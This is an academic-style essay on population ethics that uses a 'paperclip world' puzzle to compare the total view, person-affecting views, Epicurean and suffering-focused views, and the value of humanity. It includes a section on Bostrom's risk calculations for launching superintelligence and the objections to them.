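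Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account removes this jump. It discounts future welfare more heavily the weaker the psychological connections between the person at the time of death and the person who would have enjoyed it. These connections include memories, intentions and lasting character traits. An adult has strong connections to the person they would be over the coming decades, while a newborn has hardly any.

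Thomas illustrates the account with a doctor who can save either a newborn or a 20-year-old, each of whom would then live to 60. The newborn would lose more years, 60 against 40. But suppose that a newborn has a full stake in the three years of infancy, a half stake in the 12 years of childhood and no stake in the 45 years after that. At one unit a year:

Newborn's loss = (3 × 1) + (12 × ½) + (45 × 0) = 9

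20-year-old's loss = 40 × 1 = 40

Thomas counts ten units a year, so the original figures are 90 and 400. If the ten people in the puzzle have a full stake in their remaining years, their loss is still 400. If they had been newborns, the deprivation account would put their loss at 800, while the time-relative interest account, with Thomas's stakes, would put it at only 90.

McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* holds that dying immediately after beginning to exist is not significantly different from never existing. But a death at 30 that takes away 40 good years is a grave misfortune. This makes the contrast between the ten and the 1,000 easier to accept, because we no longer have to believe that everything changes the instant a life begins.

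However, it matters when we measure someone's stake. Suppose a newborn and a 20-year-old will both die in 20 years unless a doctor treats one of them today, and whoever is treated will live to 60. Judged by their stakes today, the 20-year-old would lose 20 years without treatment and the newborn would lose nothing. But in 20 years, the former newborn will have a full stake in 40 more years of life, and the other patient will have a stake in only 20. A doctor who had gone by today's stakes and treated the 20-year-old would then regret it. Thomas points out that presentists face the same problem, but with whole people instead of stages of a life.

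McMahan thinks we have a moral reason to give someone the noncomparative benefit of a good life, but a weaker reason than we have to give an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway and has a stake in it. On this view, the answer is more than 400. If a year for one of the 1,000 counts half as much as a year for one of the ten, the later people still account for 40,000 units. Their share is smaller than the ten's only if each of their years counts less than 1/200 as much. Anyone who gives future people even a small weight is therefore much closer to the total view in this case than to Narveson.

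### Whether the later people have a complaint

Contractualism also gives existing people a special place, so Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, does not count the missing lives among the reasons extinction is wrong. On this view, only individuals can object to a principle. If one of the ten presses the button, the other nine can object to losing 40 years each, but none of the 1,000 will ever exist to object. Beard and Kaczmarek dispute this step. The loss of civilization, considered apart from its effects on people, does not burden any individual either.

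Under contractualism, the 20 people the timer kills could object to it even though they are not yet born when someone sets it. In this respect, contractualism fits the necessitarian rule better than the presentist one.

But this argument does not give the figure of 400. Contractualists in the tradition of T. M. Scanlon usually compare objections one person at a time instead of adding them up, so the nine deaths do not combine into one complaint of 360 years. Contractualism is also a theory of what people owe to one another, so a contractualist can say that pressing the button wrongs only nine people and still regard the paperclip world as worse by 80,400 units.

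### Betting everyone's life on superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) works out what a person-affecting view implies for the decision whether to build a superintelligence that might kill everyone. The paper considers the interests of people who already exist and leaves the impersonal perspective for later work.

In the simplest model, we either launch a superintelligence now or never build one. Without it, people now alive have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when:

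(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

1 − x > 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 2.9%

x < 97.1%

If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If the launch adds only 20 years, so that people can expect to live 60 more, the threshold drops to 33%.

The calculation treats the death of everyone the same as 8 billion separate deaths. The total view also counts future people. Suppose 10¹⁷ of them would live 80 years each if humanity survives, and a successful launch would not affect them. On the total view, the extra years for people now alive would then justify a risk of only about 1 in 700,000. That figure differs from 97% almost entirely because it counts future people.

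In Bostrom's later models, we can wait while research makes the technology safer. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under the basic timing formula is after about nine years, when the risk is about 19%. Waiting longer would reduce the risk further, but more of the people now alive would die before the launch. Other versions include people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have, which generally makes waiting more attractive.

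Bostrom states that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He has since said that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it might be one part of a more complex view. He has also said that the 97% figure is the risk below which a launch increases life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom replies that most living people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves, and that many care about future generations. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom notes that old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents, and that these wishes might roughly cancel out. But this covers only concern for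 people who already exist. On a desire theory of welfare, existing people's hopes for humanity could count as part of their own good, so even a strict person-affecting view might put the ten's loss above 400.

Haggstrom also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent, and thinks such a step should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This objection would apply even if the calculation were right, because what is good for people doesn't determine who may risk their lives.

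Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom allows x to be read as the expected fraction of the population that dies. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. Yet if we give any weight to humanity's future, the gamble is worse, because it probably leaves no survivors. Bostrom replies that the model ignores how benefits are distributed, and that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance.

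The time-relative interest account also lowers the highest risk worth taking. Thomas imagines a version of the biblical Methuselah, who lives for 969 years but whose psychological connections to his future self fade out after 137. If we all changed at that rate, at most 137 of the 1,400 years could count as a benefit to us now, and the highest worthwhile risk would be about 70%. That is still extremely high, so most of the willingness to gamble comes from leaving out future people rather than from the promise of a 1,400-year life.

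### When the choice changes who is born

The timer in the earlier example was secret, so the same people were born in both worlds. Few real choices are like that. Suppose the ten openly adopt a convenient source of energy that will turn everything into paperclips in a hundred years. People will then live in different places, meet different partners and have children at different times than they would have otherwise. Before long, no one will be born in both worlds.

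This creates what Parfit called the non-identity problem. The 20 people who die early would never have existed without the new energy source, and their lives are worth living, so it doesn't seem to have made them worse off. The only other later people who could be counted exist only in the happy world, so the necessitarian leaves them out too. The loss on the necessitarian's view therefore drops from 800 to zero, although just as many people die at the same ages.

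Thornley describes a simpler case in which we must create either a healthy person with 100 units of welfare or a different, unhealthy person with 1 unit. Narrow views count someone as existing anyway only if that very person exists in both outcomes, so on these views we may create either. Most people think we should create the healthy one.

Wide views give that answer by pairing people across the two outcomes. They first pair each person with the same person in the other outcome, if there is one, and then pair as many of the remaining people as possible. With the new energy source, the 40 later people in the paperclip world have counterparts among the 1,000 in the happy world. In 20 of these pairs, both people live 80 years. In the other 20, the person in the paperclip world lives 40 years and the counterpart lives 80, so the loss is again 800 years. The other 960 people in the happy world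 still have no counterparts, so they add nothing to the loss.

This restores the verdict but gives up one of the reasons for the view. The healthy person's life is not better for the unhealthy person, who would never have existed, so a wide view ranks the outcome with the healthy person higher even though it is better for nobody. A defender who thinks existence can't be better than non-existence has to give up the claim that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone.

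Wide views also have trouble when we make the choice in two steps. Suppose someone creates Amy, whose life is barely worth living, and years later declines to create Bobby, whose life would have been wonderful. Neutrality seems to allow each step, but together they produce the outcome that a wide view forbids in a single choice between the two children. Defenders could say that the sequence is wrong only if the parent foresaw the later opportunity, or intended all along to pass it up. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* questions whether intentions can affect what is permissible in this way.

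A defender could instead keep a narrow view and explain differently what is wrong with the new energy source. The 20 may have a complaint about being killed at 40 even if they owe their existence to the thing that kills them. That seems right, but it is a claim about wrongness, and it doesn't change the value of the two worlds on the narrow view.

### People who split in two

Thornley uses a fission case to challenge the distinction between people who exist anyway and extra people, whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue into each. Without the operation, Anna has a life worth 80 units. With it, she has 70 units before the split, and Lefty and Righty then have 100 each.

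If Lefty and Righty are both extra people, a hard view forbids the operation, because Anna gets 70 units instead of 80. But if only Lefty survived, we would surely think that Anna had gained more years of wonderful life, and Righty's survival does not seem to turn that gain into a loss. The hard view therefore seems to forbid what is best for the one person who exists anyway. Calling only Lefty or only Righty extra would be arbitrary, since they are exactly alike at the start.

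A compromise is to give each of them half weight. Thornley tests this with a choice between no split, again worth 80 units to Anna, and two other operations:

| | Anna before the split | Lefty | Righty | Total with half weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

If Split B produced only Lefty, it would give Anna 100 units, which is better for her than the 80 she gets with no split. Adding Righty's modestly good life shouldn't make it worse. Split C seems better for her than Split B because it has more welfare, distributed more equally. So Split C should be better for Anna than no split, but the half-weight rule ranks it lower.

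The remaining option is to count Lefty and Righty fully, as people who exist anyway. Creating happy people by splitting is then as valuable as creating them by birth is on the total view. Suppose the 1,000 later people in the puzzle come from the ten by repeated splitting, with the same 80 good years each. The paperclip world now deprives the ten of 80,400 units instead of 400, although the number of missing good years is the same in both versions. Thornley uses a similar future, in which humans reproduce a little like amoebae, to show that a person-affecting view can also require enormous sacrifices for a tiny chance of a long future.

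Defenders can reply that such a sacrifice is more reasonable when the benefits go to those who make it. Thornley admits to having no arguments left against this reply, but finds little comfort in it. Defenders could also stop adding up welfare, or deny that we must always do what is best. These changes would remove some of the unwelcome results, but someone with an impersonal view could make the same changes and avoid the original problems too.

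Another reply uses the time-relative interest account. Each person may be closely connected to the one they split from but have no connection to someone many splits earlier, just as Methuselah at 900 has none to Methuselah at 100. The ten would then have a large stake in the first few generations and little or none in the rest, so their loss would be between 400 and 80,400. This answers the argument about the distant future, but it doesn't help with a single round of splitting. If surgeons could split each of us today into a thousand people with lives barely worth living, each of them would be closely connected to someone now alive, and a defender who adds up their welfare might still have to recommend the operation.

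## Views on which the paperclip world is no worse, or is better

Someone who doesn't count the 1,000 later people normally still counts the 400 units that the ten lose. But the paperclip world is no worse than the happy one if only losses to people who exist anyway matter and Epicurus was right that death is never bad for the one who dies.

### The Epicurean argument

Epicureans accept that dying can hurt but, as the philosopher Jens Johansson explains, deny that death itself, the event that ends the dying, harms the person who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) objects to Epicurus that dying can be excruciating. The puzzle suits the Epicurean view because it rules out such pain and leaves nobody to grieve.

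Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, divides the Epicurean case into several short arguments. The simplest has two premises:

1. Only sensations can be bad for a person.
2. The dead have no sensations.
3. So death can't be bad for the person who dies.

If death is the end, the second premise is true, so critics attack the first. Thomas Nagel imagines friends who betray you so carefully that you never find out or suffer for it. Most people think this is still bad for you. An Epicurean can answer that you might have found out, whereas the dead can't find out anything. John Martin Fischer therefore adds a man called White, who would stop any news of the betrayal from reaching you, and the betrayal still seems bad for you.

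The Epicurean can then answer that the betrayed person is at least alive, and that there is no harm without someone to suffer it. Nagel replies with the example of an author whose books everyone wrongly credits to her brother after her death. Many of us would call that a misfortune for her, but a convinced Epicurean will disagree. According to Cyr, such examples leave the two sides deadlocked.

Fischer challenges Epicureans further by asking why you should step off the track if a train is about to kill you instantly and painlessly. Futility Closet's *The Dark Side* (2016) reprints the question. An Epicurean might answer that you have a family to support, but the conversion kills the families too. If one of the ten could prevent it by lifting a finger, an Epicurean who counts only losses to existing people would see no loss to prevent, and that view is very hard to believe.

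### When the dead are worse off

Another Epicurean argument concerns time. Whatever is bad for a person must presumably be bad for them at some time. Before the turning point the ten are alive and well, and afterwards they don't exist. So there seems to be no time at which their deaths are bad for them.

Some philosophers accept that if Ruth's death is bad for her, it must be bad for her at some time, and they try to say when. Ben Bradley argues that it is bad for her at exactly the times when she would otherwise have been living well, from 40 to 80. But Ruth doesn't exist at those times, so she can't be faring badly then. Julian Lamont places the harm at the moment when something ensures that she will miss the good years. George Pitcher places it earlier, while she is alive and cares about projects that her death will ruin. Pitcher's view accounts for the loss of her unfinished plans, but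 not for the loss of pleasures she would have had without planning for them.

A better answer, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Ruth's death is bad for her because it makes her life as a whole worse than it would have been, even if she is never worse off at any moment. The deprivation account already compares whole lives when it compares 40 good years with 80.

An Epicurean can object that a life may be worse than it could have been without harm to the person living it. Most of us would be better off as geniuses, but it would be odd to say that not being geniuses harms us. One response is that missing a good harms us only if we had a realistic prospect of it. This response works for Ruth, who was going to have those 40 years until the conversion took them away.

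Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, argued that since we don't mind the ages before our birth, we shouldn't mind the ages after our death. Nagel replied that Ruth could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. This is doubtful, since a clinic could freeze a fertilized egg and choose when to thaw it. Fischer and Anthony Brueckner argue that it is rational to care more about future goods than past ones. They imagine a hospital patient who either had an hour of drug-induced pleasure yesterday and forgot it, or will have it tomorrow. A patient who doesn't know which is true will hope the pleasure is still to come.

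Fred Feldman's reply is simpler. He accepts that being born late can be bad for us, just as dying early can. That is enough for this puzzle because Ruth has the same birthday in both worlds. Anything she lost by being born late is the same in each, so they still differ by the 40 years she loses in the paperclip world.

Even if the Epicurean argument succeeds, it brings the loss to zero only when combined with the person-affecting view. Someone who holds the total view could agree that death isn't bad for Ruth and still rank the paperclip world 80,400 units lower. Together, the Epicurean and person-affecting views imply only that the paperclip world is no worse. For it to be better, the happy world must contain something bad that the conversion prevents.

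The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Epicurus may have accepted negative hedonism, on which pain is bad for us and nothing is good for us in itself. A painless death would then deprive Ruth of nothing good in itself and spare her every future headache. The encyclopedia rejects this view as absurd, because it implies that we should never put up with pain for the sake of pleasure and should end our lives as quickly and painlessly as we can. Some recent philosophers have defended related claims about happiness with more careful arguments.

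### Happiness that nobody misses

David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a harm if the life contains any pain at all. The argument is based on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure:

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it |

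Suppose each of the 1,000 later people has 85 units of pleasure and 5 of pain, for a net welfare of 80. On the total view, the paperclip world lacks 80,000 units of welfare. Benatar would say that it avoids 5,000 units of pain and that the missing pleasure is no loss. If the 1,000 people had only pleasure, he would consider the two worlds equally good as far as those people are concerned.

Benatar supports his asymmetry partly by observing that we feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. His asymmetry would also explain the procreation asymmetry. Critics ask why the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, if the absence of pleasure can be bad only when somebody exists to miss it.

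The asymmetry doesn't apply to Ruth and the other nine, who already exist and can be deprived of pleasure. Someone who agrees with Benatar could therefore be appalled by the conversion and still hope that the ten have no children.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) reaches a similar position by arguing that, other things being equal, having a satisfied desire is no better than not having the desire. Making someone thirsty and then giving them water does them no good. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, Fehige writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

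On this view, the 1,000 later people add nothing to the happy world if they get everything they want, and they make it worse if they don't. But the conversion frustrates the ten, who presumably want to go on living. Suppose it ruins five important plans for each of the ten, and that each of the 1,000 would have had one equally important plan fail. The paperclip world then has 50 frustrated plans and the happy world has 1,000, so the paperclip world is better. If all the later people's plans succeeded, the happy world would be better, but only because the conversion frustrates the ten.

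*Minimalist Axiologies* (Ajantaival, 2024) uses the term "minimalist" for all views on which the best world is the one with the least of something bad, such as suffering or frustrated desires. On these views, nothing has positive value in itself that could make up for the bad. Friendship and joy still matter because they prevent or relieve problems. Ajantaival, who works for the Center for Reducing Suffering, a nonprofit, thinks the usual alternative, that enough pleasure can make up for any pain, needs more defence than it gets. On that view, a life with years of unbearable agony and a great deal of bliss can be better than a life with no troubles at all.

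Ajantaival (2022) accepts that, on minimalist views that consider only experience, no world could be better than an empty one, although a world of perfectly untroubled lives would be just as good. A single small problem would make even a vast paradise worse than an empty world, so the paperclip world would be better if 999 of the later people had perfect lives and the last one had a toothache. Other minimalist views also count unfelt harms, such as the ruin of a person's life projects, so on those views the deaths of the ten could make the paperclip world worse.

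### A few miserable lives

Hardly anyone would give up a happy world to prevent a toothache, but preventing extreme suffering is a stronger reason to do so. Suppose five of the 1,000 later people have terrible lives, at −100 each. The other 995 have 79,600 units of happiness between them, and the ten still gain 400 from living to 80. The happy world therefore has 80,000 units of extra happiness and 500 of misery.

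| Weight given to misery | Better world | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The same as happiness | Happy | 79,500 |
| 100 times as much | Happy | 30,000 |
| 200 times as much | Paperclip | 20,000 |
| Only misery counts | Paperclip | 500 |

The two worlds tie if misery counts 160 times as much as happiness. With any fixed weight, however, enough additional happy people would make the happy world better again. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines an argument that some suffering is too terrible for this. Its conclusion is that there is a kind of tortured life so bad that adding even one to a world makes it worse, however many happy lives come with it. Mogensen calls this lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, or LTNU. The argument has five premises:

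1. Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Separability: adding the same people to both populations doesn't change which is better.
4. Priority of torture: some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
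5. Outweighability: for any group of happy lives, adding them makes a world worse if enough lives not worth living come with them, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

Suppose that one tortured life is no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then, by separability and transitivity, two tortured lives are no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and so on up to ten billion tortured lives and ten million billion slightly bad ones. This contradicts the priority of torture. The same argument works for any number in place of a million, so, given completeness, one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.

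By outweighability, adding the 995 happy people would be a change for the worse if enough slightly bad lives were added with them. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, so adding the 995 with one tortured person is also a change for the worse, and LTNU follows.

If −100 is bad enough to count as torture, LTNU implies that the happy world is worse than a history containing only the hundred who died before the turning point. The paperclip world is that history plus ten people with 40 good years each, which is surely no worse than the history alone. So the happy world is also worse than the paperclip world, despite the extra years the ten get in it.

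Mogensen doesn't endorse LTNU and looks for the best premise to reject. Giving up transitivity seems unacceptable, and giving up separability brings back the problem about ancient Egypt. If we give up completeness, a similar argument still shows that there is some large number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness can make up for. Even if that number is ten billion, it is only one in every 10¹⁸ of the 10²⁸ future lives in Newberry's pessimistic estimate.

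We could reject the priority of torture and accept that ten billion people in agony would be better than a large enough number of people whose lives are just short of worth living. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and many find it as hard to accept as Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

Or we could reject outweighability and say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. The view that gives each person a pair of numbers, one for higher goods and one for lower pleasures, implies this. One life at (100, 0) and a billion at (0, −1) add up to (100, −1 billion), which still ranks above zero. Mogensen points out that whether we accept outweighability matters for the actual world, which has about 20 billion chickens and 10,000 trillion ants. If most animals' lives are slightly bad, outweighability makes it much easier for suffering to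 outweigh happiness overall.

A more direct argument for LTNU appeals to Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Many readers sympathize with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks this is because the city wrongs the child by using the child. He no longer shares the reaction if the child lives far away and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the child's misery. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* replies that even this child's misery is far from the worst possible, so a defender of LTNU can set the threshold at more severe suffering.

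### A world that chooses to have no children

Vinding (2022) tests whether missing happy lives are what we object to in extinction, using a case like the earlier one in which the ten choose to have no children. Everyone in this case strongly prefers not to have children. Robots without feelings care for the old, nobody regrets that humanity will end, and everyone thinks this is the best outcome. The case removes the frustrated desires, lack of consent and violence that usually come with extinction. Vinding thinks it is then no longer clear what is bad about extinction.

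The case also creates a dilemma for people who think we should always produce the best outcome and that happy lives make outcomes better. Suppose the only way to get a happy future population is to press a button that forces the inhabitants to have children. In a harsher version, the button also makes the inhabitants suffer intensely for much of their lives. If each of the ten's remaining 40 years becomes as bad as it would have been good, they lose 800 units and the later people gain 80,000, so pressing the button gives the better outcome on the total view. Vinding argues that if we refuse to press it, we can't think that creating happy lives is very important.

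This last step doesn't follow, because we might refuse to force people to have children on the grounds that it violates their rights, and still think that the world with the children would be better. The case is also less neutral than it looks, because everyone in it wants humanity to end. If the inhabitants didn't mind either way, and happy children would appear without burdening anyone, fewer people would say that nothing is lost without them.

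### Ending a happy world painlessly

The main objection to all these suffering-focused views is that they seem to favour painlessly destroying a world where nearly everyone is happy. Ajantaival replies that we may be biased towards whatever already exists, and asks whether an outsider should create such a world from nothing, including its suffering. If only future experiences matter, leaving the world alone is equivalent to creating it. Some people would hesitate to create 995 happy people if it meant creating five in torment. But this thought experiment treats Ruth as if she didn't exist yet, so anyone who thinks death is bad for her will reject it.

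Ajantaival also points out that other views can favour destruction. In a world where happiness and suffering exactly balance, someone who judges only by experiences would rather end everything than add one pinprick. That is true, but ending such a world is easier to accept than ending a paradise.

In practice, most of these philosophers oppose trying to bring about extinction. Ajantaival argues for a nearly absolute rule against violence, partly because weakening such rules could lead to far more suffering later. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering, and if all life on Earth died, it might evolve again. These reasons are good in the real world but don't apply to the puzzle, where no life survives or returns.

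A more general reply is that ranking two worlds doesn't settle what anyone may do. Mogensen notes that LTNU is a claim about which populations are better, so someone can accept it and still think it wrong to press a button that kills everyone. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that LTNU only covers how terrible lives weigh against happy ones, so a defender can count killing as a further evil, comparable to a terrible life. The Center reads Benatar as holding roughly this view. An Epicurean can also condemn the killing, but only on the ground that the victims didn't consent, not because they lost years of life.

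But if the conversion is an accident, the wrongness of killing is no reason to regret it. On these views, the accident is good overall unless the deaths of the ten are bad enough in themselves to outweigh the suffering that later people would have endured. This is so even if the accident also prevents thousands of happy lives.

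## Views on which more than welfare is lost

Many philosophers who are neutral about creating happy people still think that the end of humanity would be a great loss, and not only because ten people die early. On their views, the paperclip world lacks something besides the welfare of the 1,000 later people, such as beauty, humanity itself, the particular things we treasure, or the success of what earlier people began. The last gives a reason to think that the shared past doesn't cancel out when we compare the two worlds.

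### Beauty that nobody sees

Sidgwick thought that nothing could be good apart from some consciousness or feeling. He wrote that nobody would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. G. E. Moore disagreed in "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he imagines two worlds that no human being can ever live in or see. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and the other is "simply one heap of filth". Moore thinks it is still better that the beautiful world exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do no greater good.

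If Moore is right, a universe can lose every mind and keep some of its value. Suppose the conversion removed only living things and left the mountains and sunsets. A hedonist would find this ending exactly as bad as the paperclips, but Moore would find it better, assuming that mountains are more beautiful than paperclips. He would think an ending in filth worse than both. So on Moore's view, we can call the paperclips worthless only if we stipulate that they are neither beautiful nor ugly, as well as mindless.

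On this view, something is lost even if no one is left to care, but the loss is very small. In *The Ideal*, a later chapter, Moore calls the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with that of the consciousness of beauty. There he ranks the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects as by far the most valuable things we know. So most of the value he would find lacking in the paperclip world is that of love and appreciation, which need minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he treated what is good for a person as simply good and located in that person's life. That brings his main reason for preferring the happy world close to the total view. He implicitly gave up the claim about unseen beauty in his later book *Ethics* (1912).

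A case in Handfield's *A good exit* suggests that unseen beauty is worth little. A meteorite is going to kill everyone. In one version, it also vaporizes every work of art. In the other, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence survive for some time with nobody to look at them, but one person first suffers something like a hard kick in the shins. Handfield finds it extremely difficult to accept that saving the pictures would be worth the kick. If it wouldn't be, the loss of unseen beauty can't explain why turning a universe into paperclips is a catastrophe.

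### Humanity as something valuable in itself

Johann Frick denies that the happiness of possible people is a reason to create them, but argues in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) that extinction matters because humanity has final value. That is, humanity is valuable for its own sake, like a great work of art or a wonder of nature. The right response to such a thing includes being disposed to ensure that it survives. On this view, the loss at the turning point is the loss of humanity, rather than of a thousand possible people.

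Frick doesn't quantify this value, and it presumably doesn't grow in proportion to the population. If a million people instead of 1,000 came after the ten, the conversion would still destroy only one humanity. Frick also thinks that the reason to preserve humanity is a reason to preserve it in a flourishing state, and that bad enough lives would outweigh or cancel that reason.

It is also unclear what humanity is. Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'* (2024) points out that few people, when pressed, think it is simply all living humans. Most seem to have in mind something more like a corporation, which is independent of its members. If humanity is only the ten people alive at the turning point, its destruction is hard to distinguish from their deaths, but if it is something more, Frick's defenders need to explain what else the paperclip world has lost.

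Something valuable for its own sake doesn't need anyone to appreciate it, so the loss could remain after everyone has gone. But Frick's argument is about how people should respond to what is valuable, and in the paperclip world nobody is left to respond. His argument gives the ten a reason not to press the button. To conclude that an accidental conversion makes the universe worse, we also have to assume that a universe is better for containing things that are valuable for their own sake. James Fanciullo, who criticizes this family of views in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reads Frick as holding something like this.

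Fanciullo objects that nobody can justify an answer to how much the extra value weighs. To adapt his argument to our example, suppose the ten live to 80 in both worlds, and that 500 of the later people have lives worth 1 unit each while the other 500 have lives worth −1. The later welfare adds up to zero, so humanity's final value makes survival better than extinction. Now change one of the good lives to −1, so the total is −2. If survival is no longer better than extinction, humanity's value seems to be at most two units, which is tiny beside the 80,000 in the original case.

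If survival is still better, it must stop being better at some point as we replace more good lives with bad ones. If humanity is worth 200 units, survival and extinction are equally good when 400 lives are good and 600 are bad. But Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose 200 over 20 or 700.

A defender could say that survival and extinction are then too different to compare exactly. Similarly, perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal, since one more good paper would not have put Einstein ahead. Fanciullo replies that extinction is surely better if all 1,000 lives are slightly bad. So there must still be a point at which extinction becomes better, and the defender can't say where it is.

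Fanciullo admits that this doesn't prove the view false, because there may be a correct weight that we don't know. We have the same difficulty with many other values, such as liberty and happiness. The argument that humanity's value must be tiny also has a gap. A defender could hold that humanity is worth 10,000 units as long as its members' lives are not bad on balance, and nothing if they are. Humanity would then have large value in the happy world, where every later life is good. But on this view, one slightly bad life could eliminate all 10,000 units.

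Another proposal is that extinction is bad because it ends rational activity. Owen Clifton argues, in the abstract reproduced by Queen's University, that this view faces similar but stronger objections than the utilitarian one. For example, we have reason "to make people rational, not to make rational people", adapting Narveson's slogan. Clifton's point about dystopias also seems to apply, since a police state full of cunning officials might contain more reasoning than a utopia where people spend most of the day at the beach.

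### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen, in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something better. We can value something as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it, or because of its special relation to us, as someone might treasure a grandmother's ring. Cohen also argues, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given. The bias is not absolute, as *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes.

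Suppose that the paperclips later turn into 1,100 new people, who have no connection with us and live 80 good years each. Their lives contain 88,000 units, compared with 80,400 after the turning point in the happy world, so on the total view the replacement is an improvement. Cohen's conservative has a reason to regret the replacement, because everything that was already valuable is gone. Many people would share that regret, which is hard to explain on the total view.

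But Cohen's bias covers only what exists at the turning point, such as the ten people, their language and their buildings, and not the symphonies that the 1,000 would have written. A conservative who counted only the loss of existing things would find the conversion about equally bad whether humanity had another century or another billion years ahead of it. Handfield compares the bias to a moral constraint, since it is a rule about how to treat valuable things and doesn't require us to maximize anything. It is therefore hard to use the bias to judge how much worse one world is than another.

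Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows how someone who ranks outcomes could explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of what makes a thing valuable. An original manuscript may then be worth more than a perfect copy, and the happy world would be better partly because historically significant things last longer in it. Sass adds that we may still have a stronger reason to preserve such things than to promote their value.

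Things that are valuable only because of their relation to someone seem harder to count as losses here. The ten and their treasures vanish at the same moment, so nobody has to live without a grandmother's ring. A thing's value as the particular thing it is doesn't depend on an owner, but anyone persuaded by the Uffizi case will doubt that the thing is worth much with nobody to appreciate it.

### Projects that need successors

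Samuel Scheffler argues that, in a specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the survival of humanity. He imagines that you will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after your death. He expects that many activities would then seem less worthwhile to us. In *Death and the Afterlife*, excerpted in Boston Review, he writes that the imminent disappearance of humanity would threaten our ability to treat other things as mattering, and that the prospect of our own deaths threatens it much less.

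In the puzzle, however, nobody knows what is coming. If the ten need only believe that others will come after them, they have what they need until they die, and Scheffler's argument adds nothing to the 400 units. It adds something only if the value of what they do depends on successors actually existing. The secret timer separates these two readings, because with the timer the ten live to 80 without ever losing confidence in the future.

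Handfield thinks that the strongest reason to prolong the species comes from the second reading, and builds on both Scheffler and Lenman. In Handfield's model, the welfare of generation *i* is the sum of two kinds of goods:

wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

A generation's private goods, pᵢ, are those it produces and enjoys itself. Its shared goods, sᵢ, come from later generations carrying on its projects, so they depend on n, the total number of generations. Shared goods require a real connection between the generations. If unrelated aliens happened to produce the culture we hoped our descendants would create, our lives would be no better for it.

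Suppose that each of the next two generations to carry on your projects adds 5 units to your life. The ten have no successors in the paperclip world, so they lose 10 units each. If ten of the hundred belonged to the generation just before them, those people have one generation of successors instead of two and lose 5 units each:

Extra loss = (10 × 10) + (10 × 5) = 150

This loss is in addition to the 400 units for the early deaths. It falls mainly on the last generation, and people much further back lose nothing. Handfield remarks that if people gave up philosophy shortly after his death, that would harm his projects much more than Plato's.

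But the happy world has a last generation too. If the final two generations of the 1,000 also consist of ten people each, they also miss out on 150 units. Some generation has to be last, so Lenman thinks the date of extinction makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint. Handfield replies that every last generation still has a person-affecting reason to postpone extinction. The ten would gain by it, and the people who would be last instead would be no worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed.

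Some of Scheffler's comments suggest that no finite number of descendants would be enough. In that case the ten would have nothing in the happy world that they lack in the paperclip world, because the happy world also ends. Handfield assumes instead that our projects need to continue only for a substantial but finite time after our deaths. This is more plausible, but it limits the harm. In the example, nothing that happens after the second generation of successors makes any difference to the ten.

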